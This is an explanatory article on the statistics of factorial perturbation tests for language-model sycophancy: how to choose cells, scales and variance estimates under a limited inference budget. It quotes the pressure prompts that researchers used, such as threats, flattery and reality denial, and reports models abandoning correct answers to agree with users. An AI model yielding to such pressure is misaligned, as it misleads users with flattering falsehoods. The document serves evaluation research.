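# Statistical design for factorial perturbation evaluations under limited inference budgets

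## What is being measured, and why the full grid costs so much

In a factorial perturbation evaluation, an evaluator asks a language model the same questions many times and changes only the surrounding text. In one version the question stands alone, in another the user claims to be an expert, and in a third the user both flatters the model and threatens to stop using it. Comparing the answers shows how far each pressure, alone or combined with others, moves the model from the answer it would otherwise give. Evaluators run these tests because language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

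Each extra pressure at least doubles the number of versions of every question, so a test with six pressures and a few hundred questions can need more than a hundred thousand calls to the model. The statistical problem is to get usable results from a fraction of those calls, with confidence intervals that reflect the uncertainty added by making fewer of them.

### One question, asked several ways

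Almost any current model will pick nitrogen when asked plainly which gas makes up most of the air, with oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and argon as the options. A user can also claim that the answer is oxygen and press the model to agree. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, wrote short passages that apply four kinds of this pressure. The directive control passage begins "You must follow my instructions exactly and do what I say". In personal derogation, the user warns that failure would show the model to be "not as smart and capable as people claim". In conditional approval, the user offers "I will trust you more and keep using you" in return for the preferred answer, and in reality denial, the user insists that "my description of reality is the one you must follow". The researchers also varied the system message, the standing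 instruction that comes before the user's turn, to prioritize either accuracy or the user's satisfaction.

The question about the air is an *item*, and its content stays fixed throughout. Each feature the evaluator varies is a *factor*, and the settings it can take are its *levels*, here on and off. A *condition* is one combination of levels of all the factors, for instance flattery on, threat on and everything else off. An and colleagues used five two-level factors, which gave 2⁵ = 32 conditions. One item under one condition is a *cell*, and the full grid contains every cell. With about 30,000 items, their full grid had about 960,000 cells per model. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce "nitrogen" four times and "oxygen" once. Each independent response from the same cell is a *repeat*.

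### Four ways to be susceptible

*Susceptibility* is a general word for how much a manipulation changes a model's behaviour. Two evaluators who use it may be measuring different things, partly because they may have chosen different behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that scores giving in to factual rebuttals, but as the least on one that scores validation and indirectness in personal advice. Even after settling on a behaviour, such as choosing the user's wrong answer, an evaluator must decide how to summarise the change in it, and that decision determines which calls are worth paying for.

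The simplest summary is the average main effect in percentage points, which is the error rate with the factor on minus the error rate with it off, averaged over the items and the settings of the other factors. For example, *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave three models the same content as a question or as a non-question, such as a plain statement or a declared belief. It found a gap of 24 percentage points between the two on its sycophancy scale.

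A main effect takes the fewest calls to estimate, because every call counts towards every factor. A response under "flattery on, threat off" belongs to the "on" half of the flattery comparison and to the "off" half of the threat comparison. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) say factorial trials are popular in medicine for the same reason, since all the patients contribute to the analysis of both treatments. An evaluator who wants only main effects can leave many cells empty, as long as the remaining ones are well balanced.

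The average, however, depends on the mix of items. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked each question neutrally and then pushed a chosen answer for three scripted turns. Across eight models, the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing that answer ranged from 1.3% on easily checked facts to 77.0% on personal choices. A single average therefore mostly reflects how many items of each type the evaluator included.

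Statisticians often prefer to measure effects in log-odds. If *p* is the error rate, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. An effect is an amount added to the log-odds. An and colleagues coded "off" as −1 and "on" as +1, so switching a factor on moves the log-odds by twice its published coefficient. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the coefficient of reality denial on yielding to a wrong hint was 2.34. The full effect is therefore 4.69, which multiplies the odds of yielding by about 109. Without the doubling, the multiplier would appear to be about 10. Estimating effects on this scale takes a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. A 2% error rate on 500 items gives only ten errors, and a condition with no errors has log-odds of minus infinity.

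The flip rate measures something narrower, the share of items answered correctly without pressure that the model gets wrong under pressure. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) defines it using *S* = log P(*a*) − log P(*b*), where P(*a*) and P(*b*) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the true answer and to a false one. A flip occurs when *S* is positive under the neutral prompt and negative under the manipulation, so the manipulation has to lower *S* by more than its starting value. The flip rate therefore combines how strongly the model initially prefers the truth with how far pressure shifts that preference. A model with small margins and low sensitivity to pressure can have the same flip rate as one with large margins and high sensitivity.

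De Marez and colleagues could read those probabilities directly because they used models with public weights. An evaluator who sees only sampled answers can mistake chance errors for flips. If a model answers an item correctly 60% of the time without pressure, it still has a 40% chance of missing on the next call after passing a single neutral check. If that call carries a threat, the evaluator records the miss as a flip, even though the threat did not cause it. Estimating the flip rate therefore requires repeated calls in the neutral condition, while a main effect can often be estimated without them. Yang and colleagues began every conversation with a neutral turn and used the other twelve conversations on the same item to judge whether the model could solve it. On their hard logic puzzles, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about items they reliably solved and 35.5% of those about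 items they could not solve. The higher rate looks more like models deferring because they did not know the answer than abandoning one they knew.

A safety evaluator may care more about the worst condition than about the average. De Marez and colleagues take the highest flip rate that any manipulation produces in a given model. This is the hardest summary to estimate, because a design that skips conditions may skip the worst one, and the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the same bias in model rankings in *SOTA or Luck?*. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% among 173 entries was inflated by 0.9 points. The same reasoning applies to pressures. If 64 conditions all had a true error rate of 20%, and the evaluator measured each with 500 independent responses, the highest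 estimate would be too high by about 4 points on average.

Each item also has a worst case, and the condition that produces it can differ from item to item. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates accuracy averaged over rewordings of a question from a stricter measure of reliable capability, and the same distinction applies to pressures. The stricter measure is very sensitive to noise. An item with a 1% chance of error in each of 64 conditions has a 47% chance of at least one error when the evaluator runs each condition once.

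### Whether two pressures interact depends on the scale

An *interaction* is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. For two treatments, Walter and Belo write it in percentage points as *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀, where the subscripts show which treatments are on. They define it separately for ratios of rates and ratios of odds, and note that if there is no interaction on one scale, there must be one on another.

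The size of the disagreement can be surprising. An effect of +1.5 log-odds raises an error rate of 2% to about 8%, a gain of 6 points, but raises an error rate of 30% to about 66%, a gain of 36. Now give two factors that same effect and let them simply add in log-odds:

| Error rate, both off | One on | Both on | Interaction, percentage points | Interaction, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.4% | 29.1% | +14.3 | 0 |
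| 30% | 65.8% | 89.6% | −11.9 | 0 |

The two pressures seem to reinforce each other on easy items and weaken each other on hard ones, even though the pressures themselves are the same. This interaction comes purely from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls this kind of interaction "mechanical".

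When an interaction reverses the order of two rates, it remains under any rescaling that keeps larger rates above smaller ones. For example, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that an appeal to authority produced more sycophancy than social pressure in a single turn but less over several turns. An and colleagues found that the system message and the user's pressures had roughly additive effects on the log-odds of deference in the smaller open Qwen3 models, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had several clear interactions.

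When items differ in difficulty, pooling them makes a shift in log-odds look smaller than it is for each item. Suppose half the items start with a 2% error rate and half with 30%, and a pressure adds 1.5 to each item's log-odds of error. The pooled error rate rises from 16% to 37%, so an analysis that ignores the differences between items will find a shift of only 1.13. Evaluators should therefore choose the scale before deciding which cells to leave out, because a design that relies on effects being additive may give misleading results if they aren't additive on that scale.

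### A grid of 160,000 calls

For example, an evaluator might test six pressures, each on or off: a claim of authority, flattery, a threat, an appeal to the majority, a show of certainty and reality denial. That makes 2⁶ = 64 conditions. Testing 500 items under each condition gives 32,000 cells, and repeating each cell 5 times takes 160,000 calls per model. The evaluator has a budget of 16,000 calls, an average of half a call per cell. A seventh pressure would double the size of the full grid.

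The dollar cost varies widely with the length of the model's output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. If a call uses 300 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the full grid costs about $3,600 and the reduced one $360, which are small amounts for a well-funded laboratory. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before it answers, the costs rise to about $32,000 and $3,200. Grading adds to these costs. Yang and colleagues, for example, sent each of their roughly 104,000 replies to two other models for judging.

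Tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps cost even more. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), 21,730 such runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, and eight reruns per cell would have brought the total to roughly $320,000. At the same price per run, the 160,000-run grid would cost about $295,000.

The evaluator can reduce inference in four ways. One is to run fewer conditions, say 16 of the 64, with two repeats on every item. Main effects can still be estimated well if the 16 are well chosen, but some effects become impossible to tell apart (aliasing), and the worst condition may never be run.

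Using 50 items instead of 500 also meets the budget and keeps all the conditions and repeats, but it makes the results harder to generalize to other items. The spread Yang and colleagues found between task types suggests that this loss can be serious. Hugging Face describes reducing MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%, though the known savings for multi-step tasks are only 2- to 3.5-fold. These reductions preserve models' scores or rankings, but the same 100 items would not necessarily give a good estimate of a threat's effect.

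Even with repeats cut to one call per cell, the full grid takes 32,000 calls, twice the budget. Cutting repeats also removes the evidence of how much a model's answers vary by chance, which is needed for flip rates and item-level worst cases. The precision lost by cutting items, conditions or repeats depends on how the variance divides among them.

The remaining way to save inference is to use data from other models. If earlier models have been run on the full grid, their responses can help predict the cells that the evaluator does not run on a new model. This assumes that the new model responds like the old ones, but the same pressure can affect models differently. An and colleagues found that directive control made GPT-5 more likely to yield to a wrong hint and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to.

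Most of the tools are much older than language models. Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed factorial experiments in the 1920s and 1930s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, where they varied several fertilisers at once on the same field. In 1945, David Finney showed how to run a planned fraction of the combinations, and industrial engineers adopted the method to test many process settings in few trials. Item response theory, which predicts each response from a property of the respondent and properties of the item, was developed in educational testing after the Second World War, notably by Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch. It later became the basis for computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question using the answers so far. A model can take the same item under all 64 conditions, in separate conversations with no memory of the others, whereas a plot of wheat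 gets one treatment a season and a student remembers a question already seen.

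## Experiments that ran the complete grid

An evaluator who leaves cells empty usually assumes that a few factors have large effects (effect sparsity) and that interactions are small compared with main effects (effect hierarchy). If so, running 16 well-chosen conditions out of 64 loses little, because the main effects predict the other 48 fairly well. But the evaluator may publish a wrong estimate with a narrow interval if these assumptions are false.

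Checking the assumption requires an experiment that ran every combination. Such experiments are rarer than the frequent use of the word "factorial" suggests. Most large studies of sycophancy cross their pressures with models, question types or conversation lengths but put only one pressure in each prompt, so they provide no direct evidence of how two pressures combine.

### Thirty-two conditions, six models

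An and colleagues did run every combination of the system message and their four styles of pressure, on multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. To measure yielding, they planted a wrong answer in the user's message and had a separate model judge whether the reply endorsed it. For each model under test they then fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of yielding = *b*₀ + *b*ₛ·*S* + Σ *b*ₖ·*D*ₖ + Σ *c*ₖ·*S*·*D*ₖ

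*S* is −1 when the system message puts accuracy first and +1 when it puts the user's satisfaction first. *D*₁ to *D*₄ stand for directive control, personal derogation, conditional approval and reality denial, and are also coded −1 or +1, so each *b* after *b*₀ is half a main effect. Each *c* measures how much a pressure's effect depends on the system message. The researchers clustered their standard errors by item because the 32 answers to the same question are not independent.

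Because every combination appears equally often, the squared coefficients, excluding *b*₀, sum to the variance of the fitted log-odds across the 32 conditions. The last column of the table shows how much of that variance comes from the four interactions, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Model | Reality denial | Directive control | System message × reality denial | Interactions' share of variance |
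|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +2.34 | +0.95 | −0.26 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.54 | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.25 | −0.27 | −0.57 | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.63 | +0.31 | +0.04 | under 1% |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.61 | +0.28 | +0.14 | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.79 | +0.48 | −0.14 | 2% |

The assumption fits four of the six models well but is badly wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Reality denial has almost no main effect on Gemini, and its interaction with the system message is five times as large. Reality denial multiplied Gemini's odds of yielding by 3.6 under the accuracy message and by 0.42 under the message that puts the user's satisfaction first. Qwen3-Max reversed in the same way, with multipliers of 5.1 and 0.53. An evaluator who tested reality denial under a single system message would have found one of these effects and had no reason to suspect the other. An and colleagues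 suggest that some models have an implicit form of moderation that limits yielding when manipulative cues pile up, but the regression does not establish the cause.

The interactions' share for GPT-5 is only 5% mainly because its main effects are so large. Leaving out its four interactions would still shift the predicted log-odds by about 0.66 in a typical condition, compared with 0.76 for Gemini. When the yielding rate is near 50%, this is an error of about 16 percentage points. Some of the shift is noise, since only one of the four interactions differs clearly from zero. But even if an additive model ranks GPT-5's pressures correctly, it could give a poor estimate for any one condition, including the worst.

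Additivity also depends on the outcome. For Qwen3-14B, the interaction between the system message and reality denial is indistinguishable from zero when the outcome is yielding. For plain accuracy, the main coefficient of reality denial is −0.48 and the interaction is −0.32, so reality denial's negative effect is about five times as large under the satisfaction message as under the accuracy message. A pilot study that finds no interaction on one outcome therefore doesn't justify dropping the interaction for another.

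The largest gap is that the regression omits all six interactions among the four styles of pressure, such as whether a threat works better alongside an insult. Thirty-two conditions are enough to estimate 31 effects: five main effects, ten two-factor interactions, and sixteen interactions of higher order. An and colleagues fitted nine. The six missing estimates are among those an evaluator would most want before running only half of the design. Because the grid is balanced, omitting them does little harm to the published coefficients, but the shares in the table cover only part of the possible interaction. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested, and there is little reason to expect the coefficients to carry over, since signs changed even between models of the same period.

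### Thirteen pressures, one at a time

De Marez and colleagues tested far more models and more kinds of pressure, but never combined two pressures. They used 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each item was a question with two options, the true answer and a plausible false one. They kept an item only if the model preferred the truth under a neutral prompt and had produced the right answer at least once in 20 free attempts. This left about 200 question-and-false-answer pairs per model, to which they applied 13 manipulations, for a total of 147,000 observations.

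An expert's endorsement of the false answer flipped 55% of items. A random person's testimonial flipped 46%, a bribe 33% and a majority opinion 21%. When the user stated the false answer as a personal belief, the rate rose with the stated certainty. It was 17%, 24%, 34% and 47% across four levels from "very unsure" to "very sure". Five controls had social content but endorsed no answer. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, and in the fifth the user offered a reward without saying what for. All five flipped less than 1% of items.

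The ordering of the manipulations was stable across models. The median rank correlation between one model's ordering and the pooled ordering was 0.93, and the broad tiers held in 52 of the 56 models. This stability should help an evaluator who wants to borrow information from earlier models, at least for open models of moderate size and manipulations applied one at a time.

Which pressure comes out strongest, however, depends on which ones are tested. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared 21 ways of wording a user's opinion on 14 open models and about 42,000 factual questions. The strongest wording presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model. When the opinion was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the opinion to an unnamed expert had the second-largest effect, a drop of 16 points, which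 agrees with De Marez and colleagues on the weight of outside experts. But the shared-opinion prompt ends with "What do we think the answer is?", and a model that repeats the user's answer has arguably answered that question correctly. Some of the 29-point drop may therefore come from models answering the question as worded rather than from sycophancy.

De Marez and colleagues tested a claim to be a professor without an endorsed answer, and a belief without a claimed identity, but not the two together. The title alone had almost no effect, but their design could not test for an interaction, in which the title would strengthen a false belief stated in the same prompt. Seo and colleagues did attach claims of expertise to a stated opinion, and accuracy varied by at most two points between users who claimed relevant expertise, unrelated expertise or none. Claimed expertise therefore seems to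 add little even when it accompanies an opinion, although the two studies used different models and questions.

### The margin behind a flip

De Marez and colleagues also explain why flip rates can mislead about interactions. They use *S*₀ for the neutral-prompt value of *S*, the gap in log-probability between the true and false answers, and call it the truth margin. A manipulation changes *S* by Δ*S*. For two models facing the same item and the same manipulation, the difference under pressure splits exactly into two parts:

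difference in *S* under pressure = difference in *S*₀ + difference in Δ*S*

The last term is the difference in manipulation sensitivity. Flip rates don't split this way, because a flip depends only on which side of zero the margin ended on.

The researchers used the split to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On items that both versions got right without pressure, tuning raised the median truth margin by 10.75 natural-log units and made the margin move 2.67 units further under pressure. The flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. The raw units exaggerate both margin changes because the tuned models' margins were 3.9 times as spread out. After dividing by each model's own spread, the gain in truth margin was still 1.10 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity was 0.15, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.49. Instruction tuning seems to increase the truth margin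 without measurably reducing sensitivity to pressure.

Under bribery, tuning raised the truth margin as much as it did under the other manipulations, but the flip rate fell by only 0.7 points. After tuning, 327 items that the base models had flipped no longer flipped, while 301 that had not flipped now did. A flip rate can miss a gain in margin because only items near the threshold affect it, whereas every item contributes to an average margin. An evaluator who can read a model's probabilities should therefore need fewer items. Even then, an evaluation may have too few, since the 28,704 paired observations in this comparison come from only 87 distinct questions.

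The benefit of tuning also depended on model size. The tuned version had the lower worst-case flip rate in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. In a simulation, De Marez and colleagues set the average truth margin and sensitivity equal for base and tuned models, and the share of explained variance due to this interaction fell by about 80%. Most of the interaction in flip rates therefore came from differences in these two quantities, which the threshold turned into flips.

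The same reasoning applies to combining two pressures in one prompt, although none of the 13 manipulations did so. Suppose that truth margins are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that each pressure lowers the margin by 2. Either pressure alone flips about 6% of the items the model initially had right. Together they lower the margin by 4 and flip about 30%, well above the 12% predicted by adding the two flip rates, even though their effects on the margin do not interact. Low flip rates under single pressures are therefore weak evidence that a combination is harmless.

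Many evaluators see only the model's text, not its probabilities. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) used yes-or-no labels to try to separate baseline sycophancy from sensitivity. Nine open models received each situation in eight versions: one neutral, six with a social cue from the user, such as distress or a request for reassurance, and one with an instruction to judge independently. An item's sensitivity score is the share of the 28 pairs of versions on which the labels differ. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often raised sycophancy above the neutral level, while counter-arguments and the instruction to judge independently tended to lower it. Some models affirmed the user in nearly every version, so they had low sensitivity scores despite being very sycophantic.

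When the model samples its answers at random, chance variation can raise the score even if the cues have no effect. If an item has a 50% chance of a sycophantic reply in every version, its expected score is 0.5, close to the maximum of 0.57. With a constant 90% chance, the expected score is still 0.18. As with flip rates, distinguishing sensitivity from chance requires repeated runs of the same version.

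### Pressures that change with the setting

*Talked Out of the Truth* has the most complete analysis of how a pressure's effect depends on context. The experiment crossed five pressures with one-turn and two-turn conversations, five models and four sets of questions about images. In the two-turn conversations, the pressure came after the model had answered. A mixed-effects logistic regression with a separate baseline for each item covered 13,548 responses to 388 items. Adding interactions between pressure and number of turns improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 53.5 on 4 degrees of freedom).

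Those interactions were moderate in size. In a single turn, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were 14.6 times as high after a flat statement of the wrong answer as after an expression of conviction. Moving to two turns multiplied each pressure's odds ratio against conviction by between 0.67 and 1.99. The flat statement still had the highest odds in both settings, which is consistent with main effects dominating. But the changes were large enough to reverse the order of authority and social pressure, as mentioned earlier. The odds under claimed authority were 1.47 times those under social consensus in one turn and 0.49 times in two. With both settings pooled, the ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.06, which a reader could mistake for no difference.

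Interactions with the model and the type of question were much larger. The odds of sycophantic reasoning in Grok 4.2 were about 41 times as high in one turn as in two. Across the models, the second turn made sycophancy more common on pathology images and less common on the other three sets of questions. The regression had no terms for interactions between pressure and model, although the answer rates suggest that such interactions exist. In a single turn, conviction was the weakest pressure on four of the models, but Mistral Small 4 gave in to conviction 53% of the time and to a stated belief only 44%.

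Even the direction of an effect can change between experiments. In *Ask Don't Tell*, UK AISI varied the certainty of a user's claim and found the least sycophancy after plain statements, more after beliefs, and the most after convictions. *Talked Out of the Truth* found almost the reverse on image questions, where plain statements had the strongest effect and convictions the weakest. Certainty may matter differently for advice and for facts, since the image questions had clear factual answers and the UK AISI prompts, which covered hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, did not. Wording may also contribute. When *Talked Out of the Truth* tested three more wordings of each pressure, plain statements still had the strongest effect, but convictions no longer clearly had the weakest.

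UK AISI's prompts crossed certainty with first-person or third-person wording and with affirmation or negation. This design could have shown whether certainty matters more in the first person, but the published summary gives only the separate effect of each factor. The summary also reports that the choice of grader model affected scores much more than the topic did. If graders score particular framings differently, changing the grader could create or hide an interaction.

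*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested for social bias both by changing one factor at a time and by crossing factors. The main experiment collected 641,600 responses to prompts that varied the task, perspective, assigned role or emotional tone, each against a common baseline. Because this design cannot identify interactions, Gan and colleagues also analysed a complete 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 grid of the same four factors, with 33,600 responses from seven models. In the grid, the task alone accounted for 8.7% of the variance in the answers, tone alone for 1.0%, and the interaction between them for 4.7%. Tone mattered mainly in combination with the task, which the grid revealed with about one-nineteenth as many responses as the main experiment. The interaction's share ranged from 1.9% to 11.3% between models, and Gan and colleagues treat the shares as descriptive because they chose the factor levels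 themselves.

### Two pressures in the same prompt

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest published figures on combined instructions. It crossed three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, the most extreme of which described a production outage and a threatened job. Five OpenAI models each answered 164 programming problems once under each of the 27 conditions. The paper predicted the effect of each combination of format, persona and urgency message by adding the effects of the three parts measured alone, then compared the prediction with the observed result. In the GPT-4o family, combinations fell 3 to 12 percentage points below the prediction, with the largest gap, 12.2 points, in GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern, and the structured formats helped o3-mini, a reasoning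 model.

These gaps are less certain than they look. If *Y*₀ is the pass rate with a plain prompt, the gap works out as

*Y*(all three) − *Y*(format) − *Y*(persona) − *Y*(urgency) + 2*Y*₀

The plain prompt's score counts twice in each gap, and all eight gaps for a given model use it. If that score were three points lower, relative to the other prompts, than it would be over a larger set of problems, every gap for that model would be six points too negative. Three points is only five problems out of 164. Agreement between the eight combinations is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the figure of 12.2 is also the most extreme of 40 estimates. The study's significance tests compare pairs of conditions and do not test the gaps.

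"Main effect" also has different meanings in different papers. Jadhav and colleagues use it for the effect of a factor when the others are absent. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) calls that a separate effect, and uses "main effect" for the average over the settings of the other factors. A regression with an interaction term estimates separate effects if its factors are coded as 0 or 1 rather than −1 or +1. If there is no interaction, the two effects are equal. For Gemini 2.5 Pro under reality denial, the separate effect would be a large increase under the accuracy message, and the main effect would be close to zero.

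A complete grid can also fail to isolate the pressures named in its labels. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built 3,298 different test messages to fill a grid of five topics, seven tactics, two levels of stakes and three degrees of openness to disagreement, or about 16 messages in each of 210 cells. In an audit of 210 messages, two automated judges both found the assigned tactic in 76% but agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23%. A difference between "flattery" and "hostility" in such a grid could therefore reflect other tactics in the messages or other differences between them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the labels to vary the messages, and base their conclusions about user profiles on paired runs of the same message. An and colleagues avoided both problems by inserting fixed passages before unchanged questions, but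 this tests only one wording per pressure.

With the six pressures and 500 items of the earlier example, changing one factor at a time takes seven conditions: the neutral prompt and each pressure alone. Four repeats would use 14,000 calls, within the budget of 16,000. But each effect estimate would use data from only two of the seven conditions. If responses were independent and equally variable, the variance of each estimate would be 3.5 times that of a balanced factorial design with the same number of calls. The design would also cover only 7 of the 64 possible conditions, none of which combines pressures.

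The assumption that interactions are small fails most clearly between a pressure and the setting in which it appears, such as the system message, the task, the number of turns or the model. Those are the factors to cross fully with each pressure. The case for skipping combinations of pressures is much weaker than the stable rankings suggest, because none of these sycophancy studies reports an interaction between two pressures from the user. An and colleagues could estimate six such interactions for each of their models from the responses they already have, by adding six terms to the regression.

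## Variance theory for items, conditions and repeated samples

If an evaluator runs the same 500 questions twice, a model that samples its answers will score slightly differently the second time. With 500 new questions of the same kind, the score will usually change more. A standard error has to include the kind of variation relevant to the evaluator's claim. The relative size of the two also determines whether extra calls should go to new items, more conditions or repeats.

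### Variation between items and within them

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose the model gets item *i* wrong with probability *p*ᵢ in a given condition. If the evaluator calls the model once on that item, the result is an error or not, and its variance is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). By the law of total variance, the variance of a single result on a randomly chosen item is the variance of the item probabilities plus the average variance within items:

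variance of one result = Var(*p*) + σ², where σ² is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

With *N* items and *R* repeats of each, the variance of the overall error rate is

(Var(*p*) + σ²/*R*) / *N*

Adding items shrinks both terms of the variance, while repeating items shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the item probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(*p*) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Tripling the number of items, with one answer each, also cuts it by two-thirds.

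Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides total noise into prediction noise, which repeats can reduce, and data noise, which comes from the choice of items. Some evaluators rerun a test several times and report the spread of the scores as their margin of error. Wang objects that this captures only prediction noise, because the items are the same in every run.

If the claim is only about the items tested, for example a list of prompts that have already caused trouble in deployment, the variance needs to include only prediction noise and is σ²/(*NR*). One answer per item gives an unbiased estimate of the score but can't show how precise that estimate is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, illustrate this with 880 coding tasks and five planned runs of each. If the five runs always agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but an evaluator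 can't tell from one run per task that they agree. Cheng and colleagues proved that the width of a valid interval from such data can shrink only with the square root of the number of tasks. If the evaluator repeats a fixed share of the tasks and the repeats agree, the width can shrink in proportion to the number of tasks. In tests on stored responses, they used 1,100 runs on the 880 tasks, enough to repeat a quarter of them. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

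### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding the products of the deviations for every pair of results in the same group:

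SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of results, *s*ᵢ is one result, *s̄* is their average, and the sum runs over all pairs of different results within a group, counting each pair in both orders. If results in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The variance was therefore about nine times as large, so the questions provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

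A perturbation grid always contains clusters, because every item appears under many conditions. Items that test the same fact in different words also belong in one cluster. When the evaluator estimates an average error rate, ignoring the clusters makes the interval too narrow, because hard items produce errors under most conditions and those errors are not independent evidence. When the evaluator compares two conditions on the same items, ignoring the clusters usually makes the interval too wide, because each item's difficulty affects both conditions and cancels out of the comparison.

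Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, studied 16 models and 99 programming problems, with five runs of each. They found that intervals pooling all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the original 99.

The remedy is to calculate one number per item or cluster, such as its error rate or the effect of a threat on it, and to base the standard error on the spread of those numbers. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) uses a resampling version that draws whole items at random with replacement, keeps each item's perturbed versions together, and repeats the analysis many times. Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters, and simulations have tested how intervals behave when there are few.

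### Comparing each item with itself

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 500 items, once without pressure and once with a threat. The error rate rises from 20% to 30% because 12% of items go from right to wrong and only 2% go from wrong to right. Of the remaining items, 18% of the total are wrong both times and 68% are right both times.

The paired analysis scores each item +1 if it got worse, −1 if it improved and 0 if it did not change. The average score is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, which is the 10-point effect. The average squared score is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is √(0.13/500), or 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 6.8 to 13.2 points.

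An unpaired analysis treats the two conditions as if they used different items. It adds the two binomial variances, 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.37, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points and an interval from 4.7 to 15.3. Matching the paired result this way would require about 1,400 items in each condition. The difference between 0.37 and 0.13 is twice the covariance of the two results, and it is large because wrong answers tend to fall on the same items in both conditions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models and found that the paired test was more efficient by a median factor of 2.15.

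Papers often report the two error rates but not how many items changed in each direction. Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models in this situation is that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one model's accuracy. Applying the rule to the two conditions here gives a standard error of 1.8 to 2.0 points, somewhat above the true 1.6.

Even the paired variance of 0.13 mixes real differences in susceptibility between items with answers that changed by chance. With one call per condition, the paired variance is τ² + 2σ², where τ² is the variance of the true effect between items and σ² is the noise variance within a cell. Separating τ² from σ² requires repeated calls within the same cell.

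Wang separated data noise from prediction noise for differences between models, using evaluations with many answers per question. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, each model gave about 1,000 answers per problem, and the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging away the prediction noise can therefore make a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem, 8 points in a paired test, and 2 to 4 points in a paired test with many answers per problem.

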